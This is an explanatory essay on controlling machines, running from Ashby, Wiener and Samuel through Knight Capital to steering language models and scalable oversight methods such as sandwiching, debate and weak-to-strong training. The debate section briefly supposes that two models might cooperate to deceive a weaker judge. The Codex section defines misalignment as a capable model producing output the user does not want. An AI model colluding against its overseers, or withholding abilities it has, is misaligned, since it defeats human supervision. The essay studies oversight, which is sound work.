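People direct a computer largely by writing instructions beforehand, which the machine then carries out far faster than anyone can follow. A mistake in the instructions may do damage before anyone notices it. Even the people who wrote a long program may also be unable to say what it will do.

### How many responses a controller needs

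The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956) set out the *law of requisite variety* in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Under this law, any controller, whether a person, an animal or a machine, needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different ones.

Suppose rain adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 inches to a water tank each day, and a keeper who wants a steady level can drain the same amounts. Each entry in the table is the day's change in level, in inches:

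| Rain | Drain 0 | Drain 1 | Drain 2 | Drain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | +1 | 0 |

With all four settings, the keeper can always choose a zero. If the drain can remove only 0 or 2 inches, the level will be an inch out whenever 1 or 3 inches fall, however clever the keeper is. In general, if there are r disturbances and c responses, and no response gives the same result for two different disturbances, the controller cannot reduce the number of different results below r/c. Here that is 4/2, or two. Taking V as the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

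V(results) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Ashby's *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems* (1958) relates his law of requisite variety to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove from a message.

The web page *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects that a bacterium can find food and escape poisons in a complicated environment with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. This counts against Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety", but not against the theorem, because one action suits many of the bacterium's situations. Watt's governor likewise used a single valve to oppose every change of load, whatever the cause. To apply the law to a real machine, people have to know which disturbances need different responses, and they often do not know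 this yet when the machine is new.

Switching a machine off comes closest to a response that suits every fault, but it works only if the machine is safe when off and the operator acts in time. Ashby's inequality does not include the time an operator has to respond.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In a lecture in Chicago in December 1959, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who had named cybernetics in 1948, argued that people might not understand a machine until long after it had finished its task (Wiener 1960, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*). He was willing to suppose that they could eventually understand any machine they built, but they might do so too late, just as a driver who reacts too slowly may already have hit the wall. He was disputing the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that they can therefore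 always step in and change what it does.

Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by weighting features such as the number of pieces. It adjusted those weights based on past games. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play, programs of this kind could beat the person who had programmed them.

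Wiener distinguished being unable to act from not knowing when to act. Patients with locomotor ataxia have working muscles but cannot stand, because they cannot sense their body's position. An operator with a working off switch may be equally helpless if the machine processes information too fast for him to notice that something is wrong. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, where unsold stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine trained on war games that wins by the games' scoring rules but destroys the country it was meant to defend.

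Norbert Wiener concluded that people who use a machine whose action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt "had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one they really want. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats this concern as an early version of the problem of giving AI systems goals that match human values.

Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from occasional malfunctions, puts out only what has been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man".

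Samuel was right about will, because a checkers program has no wishes before someone gives it orders. Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever Greek slaves who dominated their Roman masters, but those slaves had wishes of their own before they received any orders.

But most of Wiener's argument did not depend on machines having a will. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner specified. Samuel's claim about what goes into a machine also did not show that people could predict or interrupt what came out. He had given his program a list of features and a way of adjusting their weights, but the weights that beat him came from playing games. In Burck (1964), *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in *Fortune* magazine, Samuel said the program won through memory, accuracy and speed, making in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. His explanation also supports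 Wiener, because a person who needs years to check a decision cannot check it before the machine acts.

Samuel's reassurance also depended on the idea that people must understand a skill before they can give it to a machine. He allowed that someone might build a machine as complex as a brain that acted independently, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Researchers later found a way to give machines skills without first understanding those skills themselves. In 2012 a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected brain cells, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had learned from about 1.2 million labelled pictures, without anyone writing rules for what a dog looks like.

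Another machine can intervene at machine speed, as the governor did on Watt's engine, but Wiener wrote as though only a person could intervene. A simple automatic limit might have stopped the bottle factory when its warehouse was full.

Commenting on another of Wiener's papers two decades later, Samuel (1981) called his fears "largely unjustified" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* also concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. That is fair to his broader predictions, which included mass unemployment, but his claim about machines too fast to interrupt had barely been tested by 1981, because most computers still produced results for a person to read and act on.

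### Programs too large to understand

Wiener told people to be sure of their instructions, but by the late 1960s this was hard even when everyone agreed on the purpose. In October 1968 about fifty specialists met in Garmisch, Germany, at a conference sponsored by NATO. Some spoke of a *software crisis*, because large programs were arriving late, costing more than planned and failing in use. One participant said that every new release of OS/360, the system that ran IBM's main computers, still contained about 1,000 errors.

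Others disliked the word "crisis". Kenneth Kolence pointed out that payroll and sorting programs worked well and that only large systems were in serious difficulty. Douglas Ross replied that healthy arms and legs don't help someone who is having a heart attack.

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra blamed the difficulty of programming on the growing power of computers. In *The Humble Programmer*, his 1972 Turing Award lecture, he said that programming had been a mild problem when there were a few weak computers, and had become "an equally gigantic problem" now that computers were gigantic. Computers had become more than a thousand times as powerful, he said, and people's ambitions for them had grown in proportion.

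Dijkstra had already explained, in *Notes on Structured Programming*, why size matters so much. If a program has N parts and each is correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with probability p^N, assuming the errors are independent:

| Chance that each part is correct | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

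A programmer who makes a tenth as many mistakes per line can write a program ten times as long with the same chance of getting it all right. Testing cannot rule out the remaining mistakes, because a program with twenty yes-or-no choices in a row has 2²⁰ possible paths, about a million, and each test covers only one.

*Structured programming* was a way to check programs by reading them. Many programs relied on the "go to" instruction, which can jump to any other line, so someone reading a line could not easily tell what the computer had done before reaching it. Dijkstra wanted programmers to use three patterns instead: steps in order, a choice between alternatives, and repetition. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had proved in 1966 that these are enough to write any program. Each pattern forms a block with one entry and one exit. If each of the twenty choices sits in its own block, and both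 of its branches leave the data in the condition the next block needs, a reader has to check forty branches instead of a million paths.

Better programming languages made it easier to specify what a computer should do. Fortran, which IBM released in 1957, let programmers write a formula in something like ordinary algebra, which another program translated into machine instructions. With later languages such as Pascal, the translating program also rejected certain mistakes, such as adding a word to a number, before the translated program ran. Fred Brooks, who had managed OS/360, wrote in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that most observers credited such languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. He thought the remaining difficulty lay mostly in deciding what a program should do and how its parts should fit together, which no language could do for the programmer.

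Dijkstra had been more hopeful, predicting that before the 1970s ended, programmers would need only a few per cent of the labour to build the kind of systems that then strained their ability, and would build them virtually without errors. This did not happen for large systems in general. Programming improved, but programmers used much of the improvement to write bigger programs, as navies had used better aiming to fight from farther away.

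### What automation leaves to people

A working program still needs someone to handle what its designers did not foresee. Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied operators in industries such as steel and chemicals, wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate a plant partly because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

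Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not monitor a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. People also lose skills they do not use. If a plant needs manual control once a year and five crews share the shifts, each crew takes over once in five years on average, probably when something unusual has gone wrong.

An operator who takes over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a process by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. In an emergency there is no time for this. The automatic system may also have hidden the fault. If a tank leaks slowly, the controller opens the supply valve a little further each hour, and the level looks normal until the valve is fully open. If the designers installed a computer because it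 makes better or faster decisions than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions as they happen. People who supervise AI systems face the same difficulty.

Air France Flight 447 fits her account closely. On 1 June 2009, over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could still fly the aircraft, but one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

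*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and move the controls mostly well, even if they rarely used those skills. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Automation may therefore weaken pilots' judgement more than their handling of the aircraft.

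Bainbridge recommended that operators practice regularly by hand or on simulators. Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice at work. She did not conclude that people should give up automation, and airline accident rates fell steeply as airliners became more automated.

### From intention to command and back

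Operators can be trained, but designers can also change the machine. "Cognitive Engineering", a 1986 chapter by the American psychologist Donald Norman, divides an operator's difficulty into two gulfs. The *gulf of execution* is the distance between what a person wants and the commands the system accepts, and it hinders specifying and correcting. The *gulf of evaluation* is the distance between the system's actual state and what the person can understand of it, and it hinders observing.

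His example was a bath with separate hot and cold taps. The bather cares about the temperature and the total flow, but the taps control two other quantities. If h and c are the flows of hot and cold water, in litres a minute, and the supplies are at 60°C and 10°C, then

total flow = h + c

temperature = (60h + 10c)/(h + c)

For ten litres a minute at 40°C, the bather needs h = 6 and c = 4. To cool the water to 35°C without changing the flow, he must turn both taps, to h = 5 and c = 5. A mixer tap with one movement for temperature and another for flow removes the need for this calculation. Bathers can also narrow the gulf themselves by learning to work two taps through practice.

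Flight 447 shows how dangerous the gulf of evaluation can be. Its stall warning stopped when the measured speed dropped so low that the computer rejected the readings as invalid. When a pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew who took silence to mean safety would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

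Norman's analysis applies best when someone is looking at the machine and has time to respond. Share-trading programs often leave neither.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the firm's failure that August back to 2003.

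Knight's program for sending orders to the exchanges divided each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. One of its functions, Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders when the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg, which without the counter would keep sending child orders after the parent was filled.

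In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. From 27 July, Knight installed the code on its eight servers in stages, but a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named the order program and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 emails to a group of employees before the market opened. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

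The market opened at 9:30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that these parent orders were complete but did not pass this on. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Their monitoring screen did not display that limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where these had come from.

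Knight had no procedure for a serious incident and no rule about when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Undoing the latest change is often sensible, but here it left the old code to respond to the setting, so additional incoming orders activated Power Peg on those servers too. The orders stopped after about 45 minutes, at roughly 10:15.

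By then, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight unintentionally held about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Its trades also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume.

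The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate they would have passed the account's $2 million limit within the first second. No employee could have reacted that fast, but a program that blocked new orders above the limit could have. Samuel would have been right that the machine only followed instructions people had put into it, and Wiener would have been right that it followed them too fast for anyone to interrupt.

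American law already required such a program. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and all of it had applied since the end of November 2011. Brokers with direct access to the exchanges had to have automatic controls that blocked orders exceeding set credit or capital limits, as well as orders that were wrong in price or size or appeared to be duplicates. They had to review these controls regularly, and their chief executives had to certify them each year.

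Knight checked orders before they reached the faulty program and capped how far an order's price could stray from the market. But the price cap did not cover these 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening, and nothing compared the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. The SEC judged that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident. That is easier to see in hindsight, but Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders.

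Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. The firm had reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but did not consider what would happen if the order program went wrong.

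## Getting models to do what they are able to do, 2014 to 2025

Knight Capital's computers followed instructions its programmers had written. A neural network learns from data instead, so it can acquire abilities that nobody programmed, and people then have to find out how to use them. In 2014 the American computer scientist Paul Christiano called this the *steering problem*.

### As useful as Hugh

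Christiano asked whether people who had a machine with human-level mental abilities could write a program around it that would be as useful as a well-motivated person with the same abilities. He supposed that they could use the machine only as a black box, putting questions in and getting answers out without seeing or changing what happened inside.

Paul Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, written in 2014 and shortened in 2018, uses the example of running an academic conference. Organisers who wanted a machine to do this could try to specify exactly what makes a conference good, but their requirements are too varied to write down. A machine that imitated successful organisers could never do better than they did. One that maximised the delegates' satisfaction would do whatever raised the survey scores. It is much easier to delegate the work to someone who cares how the conference goes.

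Christiano defined "as useful as" by imagining a person called Hugh, whom any project could consult remotely. A program matches Hugh for some purpose if every project that relies on Hugh could switch to the program and still achieve that purpose. The switch must not take much more time, computing power or human labour, or have significant extra side effects. The labour condition rules out a program if an expert has to check every answer it gives, unless Hugh's answers needed the same checking. Christiano also wanted the definition to hold beyond human level, so that a better black box would yield a better program.

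Christiano thought researchers neglected the problem because they could say precisely what it means to predict or plan well, but not what it means to be useful. Even a box that could run any algorithm in one step would not obviously help, since someone would still have to say what the algorithm was for. Working out how to use human-level abilities also seemed premature when no one had built them yet. He guessed that basic AI research was 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as research directly relevant to steering. He did not expect human-level abilities for decades, but he argued for starting early because the problem might be hard, his forecast might be wrong, and adding researchers late might not speed up the work much.

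A reader of the 2018 version objected that the problem starts with a finished system, whereas Christiano's later research was about training one from the start. People have since tried both writing better instructions for finished models and retraining the models.

### Able but not doing it

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, put its customers in roughly the position Christiano had imagined. They could send it text and read its output, but they could not see inside it. The model had 175 billion parameters and had been trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, not to do what users asked.

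In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more story assignments, none of them about a frog. This is a plausible continuation, because a web page with one writing exercise often has several. GPT-3 could do such tasks, but only with more careful prompting. One method was to begin the prompt with a few worked examples, so that the most likely continuation was the one the user wanted.

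OpenAI's researchers tried to define this kind of failure in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public computer code. They counted a model as *capable* of a task if someone could get it to do the task by prompting it better, training it further on far less data than the original training used, or using any other method that draws out an ability instead of adding one. They called a model *misaligned* if it produces B when the user would prefer A, even though it is capable of producing A and of distinguishing users who want A from users who want B. Without that last condition, the definition would also cover models that cannot tell what the user wants.

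To test Codex, the researchers put subtly faulty code in the prompt, with mistakes such as a count that was off by one. Codex then wrote worse code than it did after good examples. Telling it to write correct code helped only a little. The difference between the results after faulty and good examples grew as the models got larger, whereas most kinds of error become rarer with size. A larger model is better at continuing a text in the same manner, including when the text is buggy code.

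The argument has two weak points. The researchers assumed, without testing it, that they could easily train Codex to detect an instruction to write correct code. The faulty examples might also have confused Codex so much that it could no longer write good code, though the researchers thought this unlikely because the public code it learned from is full of similar mistakes. The definition also sets no limit on how much extra training counts as drawing out an ability, and with enough training almost any ability would qualify.

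### Training on preferences

Ouyang and colleagues, who included Christiano, retrained GPT-3 in three steps to make it follow instructions. They called the result InstructGPT.

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and the rest from the contractors themselves. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.
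2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second model, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so a lead of two points means an 88% chance.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 more prompts and the reward model scored the answers. A learning algorithm then adjusted the model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

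This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, moves much of the work of correcting a model into training, so users don't have to do it themselves. The reward model, which stood in for a person, correctly predicted which of two answers a contractor would prefer about 72% of the time, or about 70% for contractors whose rankings it had not learned from.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time when both had 175 billion parameters. The figure fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, so good prompting made up some of the difference. The contractors also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large, so for these requests a better means of directing the model improved its answers more than a hundredfold increase in size did.

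This doesn't mean the small model was more capable. It was slightly less truthful than an ordinary GPT-3 of the same size on a set of test questions. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, where doing what the customer asked matters a great deal. Size might have mattered more on difficult mathematics.

The training tasks also had to resemble the tasks people wanted done. The researchers retrained another copy of GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions, and the contractors preferred InstructGPT to this copy 78% of the time. Such collections favour tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering, but those two made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

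InstructGPT's training also had some unwanted effects. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspected they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility. The training also lowered scores on several public tests, although mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text recovered most of the loss. When someone explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, so better steering also helped users with bad purposes.

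OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other companies adopted similar methods for their chatbots.

### Asking people to copy what a model has made

Users of later models still had trouble getting particular results. Vafa and colleagues measured this in a large 2025 user study, in which every result users were trying to get was one the model had already produced.

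For each of ten image models, the researchers generated goal pictures from randomly chosen captions. They showed 277 people two pictures each and gave them five attempts to reproduce each one by writing prompts. Participants saw the result of every attempt before writing the next prompt. Other people then rated the results.

Raters would have been unsatisfied with 60% of the attempts, including 27% that would have left them very unsatisfied, and very satisfied with only 10%. The models did not differ much. Practice helped little, as the fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Across models, this figure ranged from 51% for one version of Stable Diffusion to 74% for Photon-flash.

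Some of the difficulty came from how the models responded to prompts. Raters compared each user's first prompt with the goal picture and the picture the model made from that prompt. In 54% of cases, they judged that the prompt described the goal picture better. If the models had followed the prompts closely, the figure should have been well under half.

Users did better when the researchers counted their best attempt instead of their last. On an automatic measure of similarity, the best of their five attempts scored 23% higher than the first on average. But even if the attempts differed only by luck, one of the later four would be the best 80% of the time.

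To estimate how much of the improvement came from having several tries, the researchers had GPT-4o, a language model, write variations on the first prompts from 100 of these sessions. It saw neither the goal pictures nor any of the results. With as many rewrites as the users had, this method achieved 52% of their improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Around half of the users' progress could therefore have come from trying again rather than from learning how to direct the model.

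A smaller study of five language models had similar results. Each model rewrote news headlines in a particular style, and 62 people tried to get the same model to reproduce 118 of them. Raters were very satisfied with only about 17% of the results. The last attempt was better than the first 47% of the time, no better than chance.

These tasks were harder than much ordinary use. Someone who needs a picture of a harbour will accept many different harbours, but these participants had to match one picture closely. In the headline study, they could not use words from the goal unless the original headline also contained them. They were also paid volunteers doing a short online task, and an illustrator with months of practice would probably have come closer. The study is strong evidence that people may be unable to get a picture from a model that can make it, but weaker evidence about how often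 this matters to them.

### Choosing instead of describing

Pictures are hard to put into words, so Vafa and colleagues also tried a method that required less description. The user wrote one prompt and got a picture. The system then altered the numbers from which the model had made the picture and offered two variations. The user chose one or kept the current picture, and the process repeated. In Donald Norman's terms, this narrows the gulf of execution, because choosing a better picture is easier than explaining what is wrong with the current one.

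One version offered random variations. Another had learned how large a change to offer at each stage by practising on a simulated user that always chose the picture closest to its goal. The researchers had 500 people test both versions against ordinary prompting, using Stable Diffusion 1.4, a fairly small model from 2022. The table shows how much the similarity score rose between the first and last pictures, and how often it rose.

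| Method | Captioned scenes: average gain | Captioned scenes: improved | Tile patterns: average gain | Tile patterns: improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Choosing among random variations | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Choosing among variations of learned size | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The trained version more than doubled the average gain. The gain measures only the change after the first attempt, so the pictures were not necessarily twice as good. The researchers also used the same automatic score to train the system and to judge it, which may have inflated the result. But random variations, made without this training, also did better than prompting on average, so the scoring probably does not explain the whole advantage.

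Nobody appears to have repeated the study with models released in 2026. Its ten image models date from 2022 to 2024, and newer ones follow long descriptions better and let users edit part of a picture. In *DimSteer* (2026), a related study of text, 16 people compared ordinary prompting with sliders for stylistic features that the system had identified automatically. Both methods directed the same small model, so the experiment does not show whether the large models of 2026 are easier to steer than their predecessors.

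### Two meanings of capability overhang

People in AI use the phrase *capability overhang* to mean either abilities that a model has but nobody has yet found a way to draw out, or abilities that are easy to draw out but that most people do not use.

GPT-3's ability to follow instructions was hard to draw out until InstructGPT. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that in 2023 his team found a promising way to train models to work through a problem in writing before answering. He calls this "unlocking" a capability of models that had already completed their main training. Under Codex's definition of capability, this would count as drawing out an ability only if the extra training was small and added nothing new, which is hard to establish from outside the company.

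Undiscovered abilities make a model's capability difficult to measure. Someone may later find a prompt that gets better results from the same model, so a test shows only the least the model can do. Safety testers have to allow for this, because they may clear a dangerous model if they fail to draw out the dangerous ability.

In January 2026, OpenAI adopted the phrase "capability overhang" for AI abilities that people leave unused. *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), published three days later, defines it as the gap between what the tools allow and what typical users do with them.

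The second document measures the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working towards an answer. A ChatGPT Plus subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees used, on average, 15 times as many as the typical subscriber. Even among active users of ChatGPT's version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis and 14% had never used a reasoning model.

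OpenAI acknowledged that this is an imperfect proxy, since comparing users does not show the most the tools can do. A more basic problem is that tokens measure how much work the machine does, not what the user gains from it. Someone who wants a recipe is no better off if the model spends longer on it. OpenAI also cited a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits AI might both use more features and save more time.

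OpenAI also stood to gain from the remedy it proposed. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* pointed out that heavier use would mainly benefit the company, and that OpenAI was equating the use of reasoning with productivity. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, announced the findings together with an expansion of that programme (Osborne 2026, *How countries can end the capability overhang*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar argument. According to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*, the companies' message was, in short, that AI models are more capable than the people using them.

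That message may be partly true, though it is convenient for companies whose customers are disappointed. Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, said workers gave AI tasks that were too small, such as simple searches, or far too big, such as solving billion-dollar problems. People who do not know what a model can do will have trouble choosing tasks for it, whereas the participants in the picture study knew exactly what the model could make and still could not get it.

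People can leave an ability unused without losing control of it. A mill owner who lets an engine stand idle can still start it when he likes. Use may also grow without reducing the amount of ability left unused. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users sent three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they had seven months earlier, but the models had improved in the meantime.

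The two kinds of overhang can also occur together. In *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a professor at the Wharton business school, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program that he had not known it could operate. Forty-five minutes later he had a film with a script, voices and music, though it was more ominous than he wanted. He then asked for an action-film version and commented on drafts without knowing exactly how the model was making them. He could judge the results because the films were short and he had written the book.

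## Checking work that the supervisor cannot do, 2016 to 2026

Much of the work people now give to AI models is hard to judge because it is long or technical. A shop owner who asks a model for accounting software may receive 20,000 lines of code that he has no time to read and doesn't know enough to check.

*Oversight* means observing and judging a system's work well enough to accept, correct or stop it. *Scalable oversight* covers methods meant for supervising AI systems on tasks that the human supervisors cannot do or check unaided. The phrase comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. They imagined a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone. Its owner could easily judge any one object but would not want to judge thousands. Later researchers worried more that supervisors would lack the skill to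 judge the work. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) described the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs.

### What a poor judge teaches

Training like InstructGPT's depends on people ranking a model's answers. If a model gives one correct answer and one wrong answer that sounds better, and 60% of judges prefer the wrong one, the reward model will learn to score it about 0.4 points higher. Training will then make answers like it more common. Hiring more judges with the same weakness would not help. Frequent random mistakes can do less harm than this shared bias, because even if judges choose the correct answer only 55% of the time, enough rankings will still put it ahead.

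After training, the operator has to judge the AI's work. An operator who knows too little accepts faulty work, and one who is too slow has to leave work waiting or approve it unread. If an AI agent finishes 20 changes a day and a reviewer can check eight properly, 60 are waiting after five days. The reviewer can keep up only by giving each change 40% of the time it needs. The plant operators Bainbridge described had the same problem with fast computers.

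Some work is much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 is right takes only one multiplication. Programs can also check proofs written in a formal language. Scalable oversight is for work that lacks such a check, such as medical advice or a long program that might contain a hidden flaw.

### Non-experts graded by experts

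To test whether a method helps a weak supervisor, researchers need someone who knows the right answer but takes no part in the supervision until the end. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an arrangement called *sandwiching*, in which a non-expert supervises a model that knows more about the task than he does, and an expert then grades the result.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this to people who describe the software they want in ordinary language. For example, a receptionist who cannot program might ask a model for a clinic's booking system. Suppose a programmer scores the system 50 out of 100 when she only writes prompts, and 80 when the model guides her through the decisions one at a time. If the system scores 90 when the programmer supervises the model himself, the new method has closed 30 points of the 40-point gap between the receptionist's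 result and the programmer's.

Bowman and colleagues tried the simplest method, letting people chat with an unreliable AI assistant. Participants answered multiple-choice questions on specialist subjects, or on a long passage they did not have time to read. They did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had without it.

In the study of medical advice by Bean and colleagues, by contrast, people who consulted a model did far worse than the model on its own. A difference in the tasks may explain this. Bowman's participants were shown the full question and the possible answers, whereas the medical participants had to decide which facts to mention and then compose an answer. Someone who is good at weighing a model's argument can still be bad at choosing which facts to give it.

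### Two models arguing

In a *debate*, two models defend opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend.

Suppose two accountants disagree about the total of 1,024 invoices, and the judge has time to read only one invoice. Each accountant states a total for the first half of the invoices and a total for the second half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks a half they disagree about and asks them to divide it again. After ten rounds they reach a single invoice they disagree about, and the judge reads it to see whether one or both of them were wrong.

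This works because a sum divides into parts that someone can check, but a question such as "Will this drug be safe for children?" may not. A skilled debater might win by making the dispute hard to follow. The two models might also cooperate to deceive the judge, or one side might be easier to argue whether or not it is true.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Both of these methods try to improve the judge's verdict. OpenAI researchers asked in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) how much a strong model could learn if nobody improved it. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of a future system. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure in three steps:

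1. Train the small model on correct labels and measure its performance.
2. Have it label new examples, train the large model on those labels, mistakes included, and measure the large model.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find its ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (student − teacher)/(ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher classifies 60% of film reviews correctly, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. The PGR does not show how many points the student is below the ceiling. Here the student is 15 points below, but if the teacher had scored 88% and the PGR were still 50%, the student would be only one point below.

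A student can do better than its teacher because it may already be able to tell a favourable review from a hostile one, so the labels only have to show it which distinction the task is about. The student may not learn the teacher's mistakes if they are scattered, but it may learn a consistent one, such as marking every review containing "not" as hostile. The researchers therefore added a term to the training that strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This raised accuracy on most of their language datasets, but it relies on the student being right when it is confident.

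With this addition, GPT-4 trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the judgement that InstructGPT's training relied on.

The effect also weakens as the teacher falls further behind the student. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports an image-recognition test that used versions of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, from different stages of its training as teachers. The student recovered much of the gap between the teacher's performance and its own ceiling when that gap was small, and steadily less as the teacher got worse. A later mathematical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the limits mainly to the teacher and to what the training rewards. The teacher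 has to do well on new examples, its confidence has to match how often it is right, and the student has to stop training before it starts to fit the teacher's errors.
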